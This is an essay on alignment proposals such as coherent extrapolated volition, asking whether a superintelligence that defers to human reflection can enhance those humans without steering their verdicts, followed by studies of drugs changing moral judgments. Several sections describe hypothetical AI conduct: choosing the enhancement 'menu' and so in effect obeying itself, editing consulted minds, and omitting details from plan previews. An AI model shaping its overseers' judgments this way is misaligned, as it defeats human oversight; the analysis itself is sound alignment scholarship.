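# Cognitive enhancement of the humans whose reflection a superintelligence defers to

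## What does it mean for a superintelligence to defer to people it can enhance?

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) counts scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skill among those tasks, so a machine that excels in only one field does not qualify, such as Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. The scientific community can do things no single person can, but it does not qualify either, because it is not a unified mind that someone could talk to.

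Some proposals for making a superintelligence safe would have it act on what humans conclude after careful reflection, rather than on its own opinion of what is good. But it could also make those humans better at thinking, by advising them, altering their brains or running their minds as software. If it did, it would be taking direction from people whose thinking it had helped to shape.

To defer to someone is to act on their judgment because it is theirs, even where one's own differs. A doctor who favours an operation but doesn't perform it because the patient refuses is deferring, but one who drops the plan after hearing the patient describe the symptoms is not, since the patient has only supplied information. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that an AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther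 together. He gives the everyday rule among friends, which is that Fred's disagreement settles the matter once he has heard the argument. Here, the authority is the person or group whose judgment designers build the AI to follow, and the verdict is the conclusion the authority reaches after reflection, on which the AI then acts.

A superintelligence would learn little from human opinions, except about what humans want. Bostrom expects it to do better than people at policy, long-term planning, and any ethical question that reasoning and evidence can answer. If it still follows human judgment, it does so because its designers gave it that aim. Bostrom sees nothing implausible in this, since an artificial mind need not share the human dislike of servitude.

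### Orders and independent authority

The simplest form of deference is obedience. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contrasts a "genie", an AI that obeys, with a "sovereign", one that acts on its own initiative. *Superintelligence 15* (Grace 2014), a summary written for a reading group on the book, describes a genie as carrying out a high-level command and then waiting for another, and a sovereign as pursuing objectives that may lie far in the future. An AI that did an ordinary office job unsupervised would count as a sovereign, even though the word suggests a ruler.

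The difference between a genie and a sovereign is small. A good genie would follow the intention behind a command rather than its wording, and either kind of AI could describe its plans before acting on them. In practice, they differ in how much say humans continue to have. A sovereign is authorized to act independently, but the people it serves can still be the authority on what its goals should be.

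A machine can follow an order and still fail the person who gave it. In Yudkowsky's standard example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. If the machine hands over box A, Fred doesn't get his diamond. In another version, a genie warns Fred that his wish is dangerous, Fred tells it to stop talking back, and it grants the wish. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between that and shooting Fred. Making the servant more intelligent may not help. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that even if a superintelligence were willing to follow instructions, people would find it difficult to give it sensible ones.

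Supervision also has drawbacks. Someone has to be there to give the orders, and the work may become very slow if that person must understand every decision before it goes ahead. Grace also doubts that a preview of the AI's plans would catch subtle mistakes. A conversation can't cover every detail of the future, so the AI would have to choose which ones to mention. It would mention the fatal detail only if it already suspected that it might matter to the listener, so an AI that had misunderstood people's values, and didn't know where, would leave it out.

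A sovereign is still not a sensible first project. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment, recommends Yudkowsky's scheme only for builders who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated goals. For the first attempt, it recommends an AI limited to particular tasks, because an open-ended mission is harder to make safe. The argument for independent authority applies to a later AI, once human orders have become the least reliable part of the system.

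### Why not give it a list of values?

A sovereign needs a goal, and its designers could simply write down what they think is good. But the AI might then pursue that goal forever. Bostrom points out that an agent with a clear top goal has a reason to keep it, since giving it up would make the goal less likely to be achieved. This is reassuring if the designers chose the right goal, but the AI would have the same reason to keep one that was slightly wrong.

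And a list is likely to be wrong, first of all by leaving things out. Yudkowsky pictures what people care about as a sum,

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + U₃(x) + …

where x is a possible outcome and each term stands for one of the hundreds of drives in human psychology. Suppose the designers' ten principles capture rough copies of the first ten terms. The AI then pursues those ten and gives no weight to U₁₁ through U₂₄₅. It might keep everyone from harm and take away their liberty, because nobody wrote liberty down. Yudkowsky grants that human minds do not really run on such functions, but the point survives without the algebra. The philosopher William Frankena drew up a long list of things good in themselves, beginning with life, consciousness and activity, and Arbital remarks that even this list is certainly incomplete.

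A fixed list of values also goes out of date. An example on Arbital is ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence to bring about glorious deaths in battle. They would have sincerely held that value, and they would have imposed it on everyone after them. Yudkowsky points out that black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus within living memory, and that people a few years from now may find some present custom just as appalling. A designer cannot put that correction on the list today because nobody has thought of it yet.

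The alternative is to specify how to find the values rather than the values themselves. Pablo's *Indirect normativity*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this approach as specifying an AI's values by reference to, for instance, what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Idealization here means working out what a person would want if improved in stated ways, such as knowing more. One attraction is that people who disagree about the values may still agree on how to look for them. Arbital gives the analogy of two physicists who disagree about the electron's mass. Neither would accept an AI with the other's figure built in or be satisfied with a compromise figure, but both might accept an AI that weighs the evidence by rules they share.

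Deferring to everyone's reflection is also meant to be fair. Programmers are ordinary people, and Yudkowsky thinks they deserve no larger vote on the future than anyone else. They would still have some influence, as he admits: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Somebody has to decide what counts as reflection and what kind of help with it is allowed.

### Ways of making people better at thinking

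Enhancement here means any change that makes a person better at thinking. The mildest kind is advice, such as supplying facts, pointing out a contradiction, or making the strongest case for a view the person has never taken seriously. Advice reaches the brain only through the eyes and ears, and the person can always walk away.

Drugs and implants act directly on the brain, and those available now are modest compared with what a superintelligence might design. Bostrom lists fine-grained control of human mood, emotion and motivation among the technologies he expects a superintelligence to develop quickly, alongside space travel and the elimination of disease. This capability is awkward for an AI that takes its aims from people, because a tool that can steady someone's attention may also be able to alter what they want.

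Genetic changes could also raise cognitive ability. Their most familiar form acts on embryos, so they would not improve the thinking of the people who chose them. An AI that waited for the enhanced children to grow up would be consulting a new generation.

Uploading, the most extreme enhancement, means scanning a person's brain in fine detail and running its operations as software in a way that preserves memory and personality. The software can run faster on faster hardware, and an engineer could give it more memory. As Bostrom notes, it can also be duplicated at almost no cost once the first copy exists. Duplication complicates how to count that person's opinion. A person can stop taking a drug, but an uploaded person can't return to biological life if the scan destroys the brain.

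### Imagined and real enhancement

An AI that must find out what a wiser humanity would say can either work out what an improved person would say without changing anyone (imagined enhancement) or improve a person and then ask them (real enhancement).

In a short paper, Bostrom suggests asking a superintelligence to estimate how people would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time, with more memory and better intelligence. In the same paper, he mentions that the superintelligence could offer people better intelligence or the option of uploading. He does not discuss what happens to the estimate once people accept.

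The enhancement in Yudkowsky's scheme is only imagined, at least to begin with. The AI approximates what would happen if someone inserted new knowledge into a person's mind, had them sit down and think for a year, or looked at their opinions after fifty more years of growing up. When a correspondent, Samantha Atkins, asked why humanity should not improve itself instead, Yudkowsky answered that the scheme was meant to give humanity a breathing space in which to grow up. He expected people's direct votes to replace the AI's predictions once people were wise enough for their decisions to match what they would want on reflection.

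If the AI predicts what an enhanced person would conclude, instead of actually enhancing them, nobody has to live with a failed enhancement. The AI can predict where several paths of enhancement would lead the same person, see how much the conclusions differ, and leave the question open where they disagree. But the person can't question their enhanced self, so they have to trust the AI's account of what that self would say.

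Even a faithful report might not help. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines "Galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe presents his ideal world, where intricate patterns of light bounce between microscopic mirrored machines. He says he can't explain its value to the original Joe, who would rather have happy puppies playing in the grass. The original may be making a terrible mistake, or his better-informed self may have become an alien. Carlsmith thinks hypothetical selves have authority over a person only if that person chooses to give it to them.

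That answer is possible because the enhancement is imaginary. The original Joe still exists, so he can listen to galaxy Joe and side with the puppies anyway. If the AI had really enhanced him, galaxy Joe would be the only Joe left, and no one could withhold the authority from him.

Real and imagined enhancement can also overlap. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that an AI could predict people well only by simulating them in such detail that the simulation was itself a person. An AI that did this to avoid enhancing anyone would have created an enhanced person anyway. He hopes that less detailed models would be enough, but concedes that a ban on conscious simulations might bias the results. A careful AI would also be unlikely to enhance anyone without first predicting the effects, so real enhancement would probably begin with imagined enhancement.

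### Whether to leave biological life

Suppose that a superintelligence designed to serve humanity has to learn whether humanity wants to leave biological life for uploaded life. Hardly anyone could answer. People who have never been uploaded might refuse out of fear or agree out of hope, then change their minds once they understood uploading better. Their present reaction doesn't settle much either. Yudkowsky lists uploading everyone, "whether they like it or not", among the possible futures that would shock people now, and points to how Americans of 1800 would have reacted to the America of 2000, including the parts of it that are plainly better.

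The AI offers to help people think about uploading. It can explain what is known and argue both sides, or provide a drug or an implant that lets people follow harder arguments. It can also upload them, which is itself an enhancement and gives them experience of the life in question that no adviser can supply. Uploaded people would already have undergone the change they were being asked to judge, though their speed, knowledge and experience of both conditions make them seem like the ideal people to ask.

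Suppose three people in ten want to leave biological life when the AI first asks. It uploads some volunteers, and nine in ten of them say they are glad and that everyone should follow. They may have discovered that uploaded life is better. Or the process may have gone subtly wrong and produced minds that are content with being uploads. Their reports would fit either explanation. If the AI had offered ten years of education instead, the share in favor of leaving might have been six in ten or one in ten.

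The AI was built to follow the judgment of certain people. Before acting on what the uploads say, it would need to know whether they still have that authority. That depends on whether they are the same people and, if their values have changed, whether they still speak for their former selves or for the neighbours who were not uploaded.

It would also matter who determined the verdict. The AI chooses which enhancements to offer, in what order, when, and how to describe them. These choices may be called the menu. If one menu leads to a yes and another to a no, an AI that picks the menu and then obeys the answer may in effect be obeying itself. This can happen even when nobody doubts the people's authority. An upload might be the same person as before, fully entitled to a say, and still hold an opinion that a different menu would have reversed. Conversely, someone might reach a view through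 their own reasoning, without any steering, but change so much in the process that the others no longer accept them as one of their own.

In a June 2004 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky argued that an AI of this kind, if it worked correctly, would be "transparent". Starting it would be humanity's own act, and the AI would not be an independent machine trying to satisfy a will external to it. This claim is easiest to accept for an AI that only predicts. But even such an AI, according to Arbital, cannot simply forecast what civilization will think in a thousand years and act on that, because the AI's own presence affects what civilization will think. An AI that uploads people to learn whether they want to be uploaded affects the answer far more directly.

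## What does "had grown up farther together" ask the AI to work out?

"Had grown up farther together" is the last of four conditions in the definition of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). The others are that people know more, think faster and are more the people they wished they were. Yudkowsky admits that the definition is poetry. He explains each condition through small stories, many of them about Fred, who asks for box A when the diamond is in box B.

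Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B even while asking for box A. He gives several reasons why handing over box A wouldn't help. Fred would be disappointed, he would look back and wish he had chosen the other box, he wanted the diamond all along, and he would have asked for box B if he had known the diamond was there. In the two-box case, these reasons all favor giving him box B. They can conflict if the AI is able to change Fred, because if it altered his tastes, he might look back on an empty box and be completely satisfied.

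A helper could tell Fred where the diamond is, let him look inside both boxes, hand him box B, or quietly move the diamond into box A. In the first two cases, Fred learns something and chooses again. In the last two, the helper leaves Fred unchanged and acts on a guess about what he would choose if he knew more.

The guess gets harder when Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and the question is what code a superintelligence should run. To answer it, he would need years of education, answers to moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask, and perhaps a better brain. Different possible futures of Fred would probably write different AIs, and Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognize any of those men as himself. Still, today's Fred already has some relevant wishes. For example, he would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he may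 not know what either of those is.

### Knowing more, thinking faster, being better

The example of the boxes illustrates knowing more. To illustrate thinking faster, Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, they would see a simpler way that needs three ropes and a teddy bear. He extends this condition to thinking smarter, for instance with more neurons, so it already includes fairly drastic enhancement.

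Yudkowsky illustrates the third condition with a hypothetical man, Fred, who decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and invented this reason to justify himself. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to become a being of pure energy who hates nobody. When the AI runs its model of Fred forward, this hope grows stronger over the years, even after he stops believing in beings of pure energy. When the AI reduces the hatred in the model, the resulting Fred is horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

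The AI only supplied a fact in the box example, but here it has changed a motive because Fred wishes to be free of hatred. Fred also wishes Steve dead, so somebody has to decide which wish may change the other. Arbital concedes that giving people more self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the rest. Yudkowsky's 2004 answer adds the clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", which means the AI first works out whether Fred wants a particular desire counted, and only then works out his volition. This excludes Fred's hatred, because he disowns it, but a man who was proud of his hatred would want it counted.

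Christian Rovner, whose question opens the paper's appendix, asked whether the AI would treat present and past humans as data and extend the trends. Yudkowsky had in mind a detailed model of each individual mind. In his view, the right answer is whatever people would say after the imagined upgrades, such as the extra year of thought. He wanted this to be a question of simple fact that an AI could estimate like any other. But there is no such fact until someone has specified the upgrades, so even an AI that never touches a real brain needs to settle what a proper enhancement would be. A year of thought, for example, could lead a person to different conclusions depending on what they read that year and whom they talk to.

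### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky offers three rough measures of how well an extrapolation is going, and expects to replace them with something more principled. One is spread, which means unpredictability. You might have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, and the AI may be unable to predict your choice any better than that. Another is muddle, which means self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't.

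Distance is how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Yudkowsky calls the person's actual decision "ground zero". At short distance, the person would readily agree with the wish once someone explained it. At medium distance, it would seem obvious to them only after long education and argument. At long distance, they would not understand it at all, which is different from finding it outrageous.

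Fred's change of heart about Steve is at medium distance. Yudkowsky suspects that people who routinely modified themselves would call it short, much like learning which box holds the diamond. Distance is measured from the person as they are now, so if an AI makes Fred cleverer, his distant volitions become nearer even though they haven't changed. He comes to accept conclusions that once meant nothing to him, and a safeguard that depends on distance gets weaker.

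As a safeguard, the paper says it should be easy for our distant selves to say "stop, you will regret that" and hard for them to say "do this". Steering humanity into one narrow part of its possible future takes far more agreement, and far more confidence in the prediction, than keeping it out of one. Yudkowsky gives the example of an 80 per cent chance that our unimaginably distant selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for no reason we could grasp. He thinks this may be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to prevent anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

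The rule is sensible because a mistaken ban on one thing leaves everything else open, but this holds only if the ban is narrow. Distant selves who wanted everyone to leave biological life could say "upload them all" or "stop them from wasting their lives in bodies". The second sounds like a warning but has the same effect. Yudkowsky's test is how much of the future a warning closes off, and by that test both versions need very wide agreement.

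He partly changed his mind within two days and left both views in the paper. He had been confusing a starting procedure, meant to find out what arrangement people want, with a lasting arrangement they would live under. He now thought the rules about agreement belonged mainly to the lasting arrangement, because a starting procedure that insists on compromise may make compromise nearly impossible to get rid of later. The starting procedure might therefore run without giving any special weight to "stop".

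Yudkowsky asks what advice he could share with al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and honestly feared getting it wrong. He thinks both sides would extrapolate people to a medium distance and let those people decide whether to listen to anyone extrapolated farther. He could accept handing the world to a volition he did not understand, but he would want a reason he did understand. If spread and muddle grow too large, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down, rather than guess.

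### Wisdom starts from the present self

Samantha Atkins suggested that the best volition might belong to a few rare individuals, and that most people might come to share it once they were wise enough. Yudkowsky replied that the AI can recognize "wise enough" only by looking at how people judge wisdom now. He illustrates this with a nonsense word: "You cannot ask what definition of flongy you would choose if you were flongier." Identifying the flongier person requires already knowing what flongy means.

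The AI can go step by step. It works out what definition of wisdom a person would choose if they knew more and thought faster. That slightly wiser person then chooses the next definition, and so on, while the AI keeps track of the growing distance from the original person. Yudkowsky compares this to climbing a mountain from the foothills, with no hook in the sky to lift the climber to the top.

The rule takes a lot of power away from the builders. Yudkowsky says that if programmers wrote their own criteria of wisdom into the AI and had it search for leaders who met them, they would be taking over the world by proxy. The same objection would apply to an AI that chose the criteria itself. But the rule doesn't guarantee a single result. Yudkowsky concedes that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard, and he is content with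 that as long as people end up somewhere good. A small difference in the first step may therefore determine the final definition, even though every step began from a person's own judgment.

### The company people grow up in

The word "together" means the AI must extrapolate people as they influence one another, rather than the person you would become if you made all your decisions "alone in a padded cell". Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to include these influences because people do affect one another, so a model that left this out would be wrong about them. He also hopes that some of these influences make people kinder.

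Infants are his best case for it. A six-month-old has no goal of becoming a human adult. The child's genes steer development that way, and the parents want it to happen. If the AI extrapolated only the infant's own wishes, it might produce a vastly more capable infant rather than a person anyone would recognize. So what someone grows into depends partly on what other people want for them, and this seems right for babies.

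The idea of growing up together is less comfortable when applied to adults. Yudkowsky considers that four-fifths of humanity might turn out selfish however far the AI extrapolated them. They might then vote to exclude the other fifth, or to "ensure that the 20% also grew into selfish bastards". He calls this a real possibility under his own scheme, but he does not forbid it in advance because he does not trust himself to write the prohibition.

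Yudkowsky does not want every social influence to count. He says the extrapolation need not seek out the most appealing trash-talk TV show. But the selection is circular, because humanity's volition decides which influences are worth including, and those influences help form that volition. The step-by-step method could solve this by having people as they are now make the first selection. They would have to separate argument from flattery, ridicule, fashion and the wish to be liked, all of which change minds. Friends often use several of these at once to talk someone out of a cruel opinion.

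The phrase also doesn't settle whether the AI is part of the group that grows up together. If the AI leaves itself out, it is modelling people in a world that none of them will live in. Arbital adds that civilization without an AI's help might go badly wrong, for example if everyone accidentally blissed themselves out while trying to modify their own brains. If the AI includes itself, it is by far the most knowledgeable and persuasive member of the group, so what people grow up to want depends on how it plans to treat them.

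The AI also has to work out the pace at which people grow up. "Together" suggests something like a school class, whose members are about the same age and learn things at about the same time. Enhanced people might not keep the same pace. An upload who thinks a thousand times faster than a neighbour does a thousand years of thinking in one of the neighbour's years. If the fast thinkers spend that time mostly with one another, they may reach the common discussion with their minds made up. The AI could hold everyone to the speed of the slowest, or give everyone the same number of years of experience, and the two might produce different majorities on whether to leave biological life. Yudkowsky does not choose between these options. His one piece of advice to humanity after superintelligence arrives is to take it slowly, but he offers that as a personal opinion, not as part of the definition.

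Yudkowsky also hopes that growing up together will bring people closer to agreement. The wishes of two peoples who hate each other cancel out, while those of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, add up like the light in a laser. Better knowledge and clearer thinking would each remove some disagreements, but he allows that humanity may not want anything in common. He later explained that "coherent" means the AI should act only where people's volitions agree, which isn't guaranteed, and keep acceptable options open elsewhere.

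### An unsolved problem of order

The AI predicts whether people will come to regret what is happening now, but its own actions are among the main influences on what those people will be like. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in one sentence, writing that he was still pondering the "order-of-evaluation problem", meaning which question the AI should answer first to avoid an endless loop.

A little notation makes the difficulty plain. Let *a* be something the AI might do, and let V(*a*) be what people would want it to do after growing up in a world where it does *a*. An AI that follows the verdict of those people needs an action for which

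V(*a*) = *a*.

The equation holds if *a* is uploading everyone and the uploads would be glad of it and recommend it. It also holds if *a* is uploading nobody and the people who stayed biological would be glad of that. Nothing in the equation favours one answer over the other. It may also have no solution, if the people raised in each world would prefer the other one, which would be a case of muddle across a whole civilization.

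Yudkowsky did not solve this. In the appendix, he would let the AI try a second order of evaluation if the first produced no agreement, and fail if the second also produced none, but he doesn't say what the two orders are. Finding two solutions is more worrying than finding none, because the AI can act on either and truthfully report that people approve, whereas it can stop if it finds none.

### Disagreeing, and eventually voting

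If someone disagrees with what the AI concludes on humanity's behalf, Yudkowsky's first response is that it is silly, and even harmful, to argue with your own extrapolated volition, because you would be inventing objections to a good answer you would otherwise have reached. But he also insists that a CEV "has no moral authority", and that he would not be obliged to move his opinions towards it. The extrapolation might be wrong, or he might differ from the rest of humanity. He writes that he needs to make his own decisions "so that someday I can grow up and vote."

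Yudkowsky would even prefer the AI not to argue with people or show them its reasoning. People who could ask their extrapolated selves for answers might stop working things out themselves, which would leave the AI nothing to extrapolate from. Silence would also keep the AI from talking people into things, though its actions could still shape them. But nobody could check its reasoning. People would be free to disagree but might still be overruled, since Yudkowsky lets a future self's predictable horror outweigh a present decision.

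The AI's reliance on extrapolated volition is meant to last only until people are wise enough to vote directly. The change has no set date and needs no separate mechanism, because your present decision always counts for something in your extrapolated volition, and it counts for more as you become less likely to regret it. Yudkowsky sees this as a philosophical advantage, since humanity never hands its future to an outside god.

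In the meantime, though, the AI uses its model to measure the gap between what people decide and what they would want, and no one else can see the prediction of what they would want. If the gap closes, people may have become better judges and found that the prediction was right, or years of living under the AI's arrangements may have changed them into people who agree with it, and a vote would not show which had happened.

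### Later versions

Yudkowsky and others later restated the proposal in an Arbital article, last updated in 2023, with three conditions: people know everything the AI knows, think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, and understand themselves perfectly with better self-control. This version drops "together". The AI improves people individually and acts to the extent that most of them would then want the same things. This avoids the question of pace, since everyone thinks at the AI's speed. If people consider all the arguments, it also matters less who presents which argument to them, unless the order in which they hear the arguments makes a difference too.

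A companion article, Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, deals with influences that should not count. If a pill would make you think it right to murder children, that is no reason to think that taking it would make the murders right. According to the article, what is right for a person is fixed by extrapolating the mind they have now, just as the number of apples on a table stays the same whatever a pill makes you believe about it. The extrapolation may include new arguments, but only if they meet conditions the person would endorse for distinguishing valid arguments from those that merely change minds. A superintelligence might find a rotating spiral of pixels that changed opinions by hacking the brain, but this would not count as a valid argument. Most difficult cases lie between a proof and such a spiral, and the article doesn't specify the conditions.

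Another addition is a check against a selfish majority. The AI would also extrapolate the volition of the people who contributed to the project, which could approve or reject the result for everyone but not amend it. If it rejected the result, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore others' welfare if they had unchecked power. Extrapolated people who knew about this check might shape their answers to pass it. Arbital's remedy is to delete any concern about the check from their minds and extrapolate them as though they had never had it. This makes their answers more honest, but the AI is then editing the people it consults, for a reason they may not share.

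In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted a criticism by Thomas Cederborg. It concerned the suggestion that extrapolated people should bargain, with one of them becoming dictator at random if they failed to agree. Suppose one person in a hundred truly wants to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. For the other ninety-nine, who would all choose heaven, the value of failing to agree is

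0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01,

which is worse than nothing. They would do better to give the one person everything in exchange for not creating hell. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who could not reliably see this problem, perhaps including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV.

In *Aligned to whom?*, on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares still give CEV as their own answer to that question. They would extrapolate all living humans, because that is the most obvious group for people who disagree to settle on. Their short description of CEV mentions knowing more and being more the kind of person one wishes to be, but again leaves out growing up together. They also consider the whole subject a distraction for now, since nobody can yet give an AI any particular goal.

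A recent defence, *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (Habryka, 2026), considers one person instead of a collective. Habryka imagines Putin with everything he wants, no need to hold on to power, and the chance to make himself wiser and learn any fact. He argues that much of what dictators do comes from the need to stay in power, and that most people, including bad ones, would on reflection want a world full of flourishing beings. He is more than 90 per cent confident that this is true of Putin. Several readers disagreed. One thought that many people enjoy power over others for its own sake, and that a wish to see the wicked suffer in hell could survive the loss of belief in God. Another pointed out that a man with a superintelligence carrying out his wishes would in effect be a god, so his religious beliefs would only have to survive that discovery.

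The imagined Putin gets knowledge, intelligence and time, but he has nobody who can refuse him anything. People ordinarily learn much of their decency from others who can refuse them. Habryka would still like an actual process to include many people, partly because he prefers his own values to Putin's, but more because rewarding whoever gets there first would encourage a race.

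## What do drugs, implants and AI advice do to people's values today?

If an AI enhances people's thinking before asking what they want, it relies on the enhancement improving their thinking without changing their values, except in ways that better thinking explains. No one can test this on the enhancements a superintelligence might design. But doctors already alter people's brains with drugs and implants, chatbots advise hundreds of millions of people, and researchers have measured some of the effects on those people's values.

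None of today's tools makes a healthy adult much smarter. At the end of 2026, brain implants are still treatments. Surgeons use them to relieve Parkinson's disease, and experimental ones have let paralysed people control a cursor or produce speech by trying to move or speak. Stimulants such as methylphenidate give healthy, rested adults small gains on some mental tests. Companies will rank a couple's embryos by genetic scores that predict intelligence, but the expected gain is only a few IQ points. Uploading a human mind is much further off. In 2024, biologists published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

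Most of the evidence on values therefore comes from treatments people receive for reasons other than cognitive enhancement, such as antidepressants or electrodes implanted to control a tremor. These treatments can show that altering the brain changes people's values, even when it doesn't make them smarter. AI advice is different because people use it to help them think.

### An antidepressant and the price of a shock

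Citalopram is a common antidepressant that prolongs the action of serotonin, one of the brain's chemical messengers. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010), Molly Crockett and colleagues gave it to healthy volunteers, 24 of them according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. On separate occasions, each volunteer also took a placebo and atomoxetine, which acts on a different messenger. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which was being taken each time.

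The volunteers judged whether it was acceptable to harm one person to save several. Some cases resembled pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five workers. Others resembled flipping a switch to send the trolley towards a single worker. On citalopram, volunteers were more likely to call the harm forbidden, but only in vivid cases like the push. Nearly all of this effect came from people who scored high on empathy, as Siegel and Crockett (2013) explain in *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*.

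The volunteers also played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. On citalopram, they were less willing to punish unfair offers and turned down fewer of them, though they judged the offers just as unfair. Siegel and Crockett report that mood didn't explain the change.

A later experiment measured the drug's effect in money. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, gave 89 healthy volunteers either a placebo or 30 milligrams of citalopram. Each person then made 172 choices that weighed money for themselves against mildly painful electric shocks, either to themselves or to an anonymous stranger. At the end, a computer picked one choice and the experimenters carried it out, so the shocks and the money were real.

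The researchers fitted a model to the choices. Apart from a correction for people minding losses more than they like gains, it says that the value of switching to an option with Δm more money and Δs more shocks is

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs,

where κ stands for aversion to harm. Someone whose κ is 0 would accept any number of shocks for a profit, and someone whose κ is close to 1 would give up a great deal to prevent one. Everyone has one κ for shocks to themselves and another for shocks to the stranger. The model predicted 84 per cent of the choices correctly.

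Citalopram raised the price of a shock from 35p to 60p when the volunteer would feel it, and from 44p to 73p when the stranger would. Over the session, people on citalopram gave the stranger about 35 fewer shocks than people on the placebo did. Both groups had the same pain thresholds, so the drug made people care more about avoiding the shocks without making the shocks hurt more.

Levodopa, which raises dopamine, had a different effect on a second group of 86 people. Those on the placebo would pay about 10p more per shock to spare a stranger than to spare themselves. Levodopa largely removed this difference, and the stranger got about ten more shocks.

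Neither drug is an enhancement in the sense used here, since neither experiment tried to make anyone think better. The experiments show that a single dose can change how much weight people give a stranger's pain when making a decision. It is less clear whether the dose changed a value or a reflex. Siegel and Crockett suggest that serotonin makes people hold back when faced with something unpleasant. That could explain the responses to the dilemmas, which included a lurid description of pushing a man to his death. It explains the shock results less well, because the 2015 task contained no lurid descriptions and a drop in impulsiveness did not account for the result.

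People also disagree about whether a stronger aversion to harming others is an improvement. Harris and Chan ask whether Jasper Schuringa, the passenger who overcame a terrorist on Flight 253, would have acted if he had had such an aversion. *Normal Human Variation*, an article on the ethics of enhancement, replies that Harris and Chan read too much into the experiments. The dilemmas used in them involved innocent victims and had no agreed answer, whereas virtually everyone thinks Schuringa did the right thing. An AI deciding whether to offer people such a drug would have to take a side in this argument before hearing any of their conclusions.

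### Psychedelics and beliefs about the mind

There is some evidence that psychedelic drugs move people from believing that the mind is entirely a matter of what the brain does towards believing in a non-physical soul. This may affect whether they want to leave biological life, because a person with the first belief might expect a good enough copy of the brain to have a mind, while a person with the second might expect it to have none.

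In *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021) surveyed people before and after a ceremony where they took a psychedelic. Nine of the questions formed a single scale, from materialism to belief in, for example, a separate realm beyond the physical world. The survey had 866 respondents, but the comparison over time uses only 122 of them.

Four weeks after the ceremony, those people had moved away from materialism by d = 0.33, and after six months by d = 0.46. (d is the difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.) The shift was larger among the 53 who had never taken a psychedelic before, at 0.53 after four weeks and 0.73 after six months. Most of those who started out as firm materialists gave up that position, some for dualism and others for no firm view. Belief in fate also rose, but in the group as a whole the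 increase had faded by six months.

People who sign up for a ceremony may already be ready to change their minds, and they attend with others who share certain beliefs. So the researchers asked the same questions in a randomized trial of depression treatments, in which 30 patients had therapy with psilocybin, a psychedelic, and 29 took the antidepressant escitalopram for six weeks. Only the psilocybin group moved away from materialism (d = 0.45). This is better evidence that the drug itself matters, but it isn't strong. The difference between the groups was barely significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.041), and patients can usually tell whether they have had a psychedelic.

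Other people also seem to have influenced these changes. At the ceremonies, those who felt emotionally in tune with the group changed their beliefs more, and the size of this effect depended on how readily they usually conformed to their peers. Timmermann and colleagues also note that psychedelics make people more suggestible. If that happened here, the drug strengthened a social influence that an honest extrapolation of someone's views would have to separate from the influence of argument.

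A more recent study by Nayak and colleagues casts doubt on the size of the effect. It followed people over time and found little or no change in their metaphysical beliefs, according to the commentary *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research*.

The psilocybin trial shows how a drug's side effect could matter to an AI that consults people. A drug offered for low mood might also change someone's opinion about whether an upload has a mind. Patients whose depression lifted would be unlikely to complain about such a change, since in both the survey and the trial, people whose beliefs changed tended to be the ones who felt better. However, psilocybin therapy is a treatment, and the trial did not test whether patients reasoned better afterwards.

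### Electrodes and personality

Deep brain stimulation is probably the closest thing doctors have to an implant that changes how someone thinks. A surgeon implants electrodes that deliver electrical pulses deep in the brain, easing the movement problems of Parkinson's disease. Early case reports described patients who moved far better but seemed like different people to their families, and many ethicists came to assume that stimulation changes personality.

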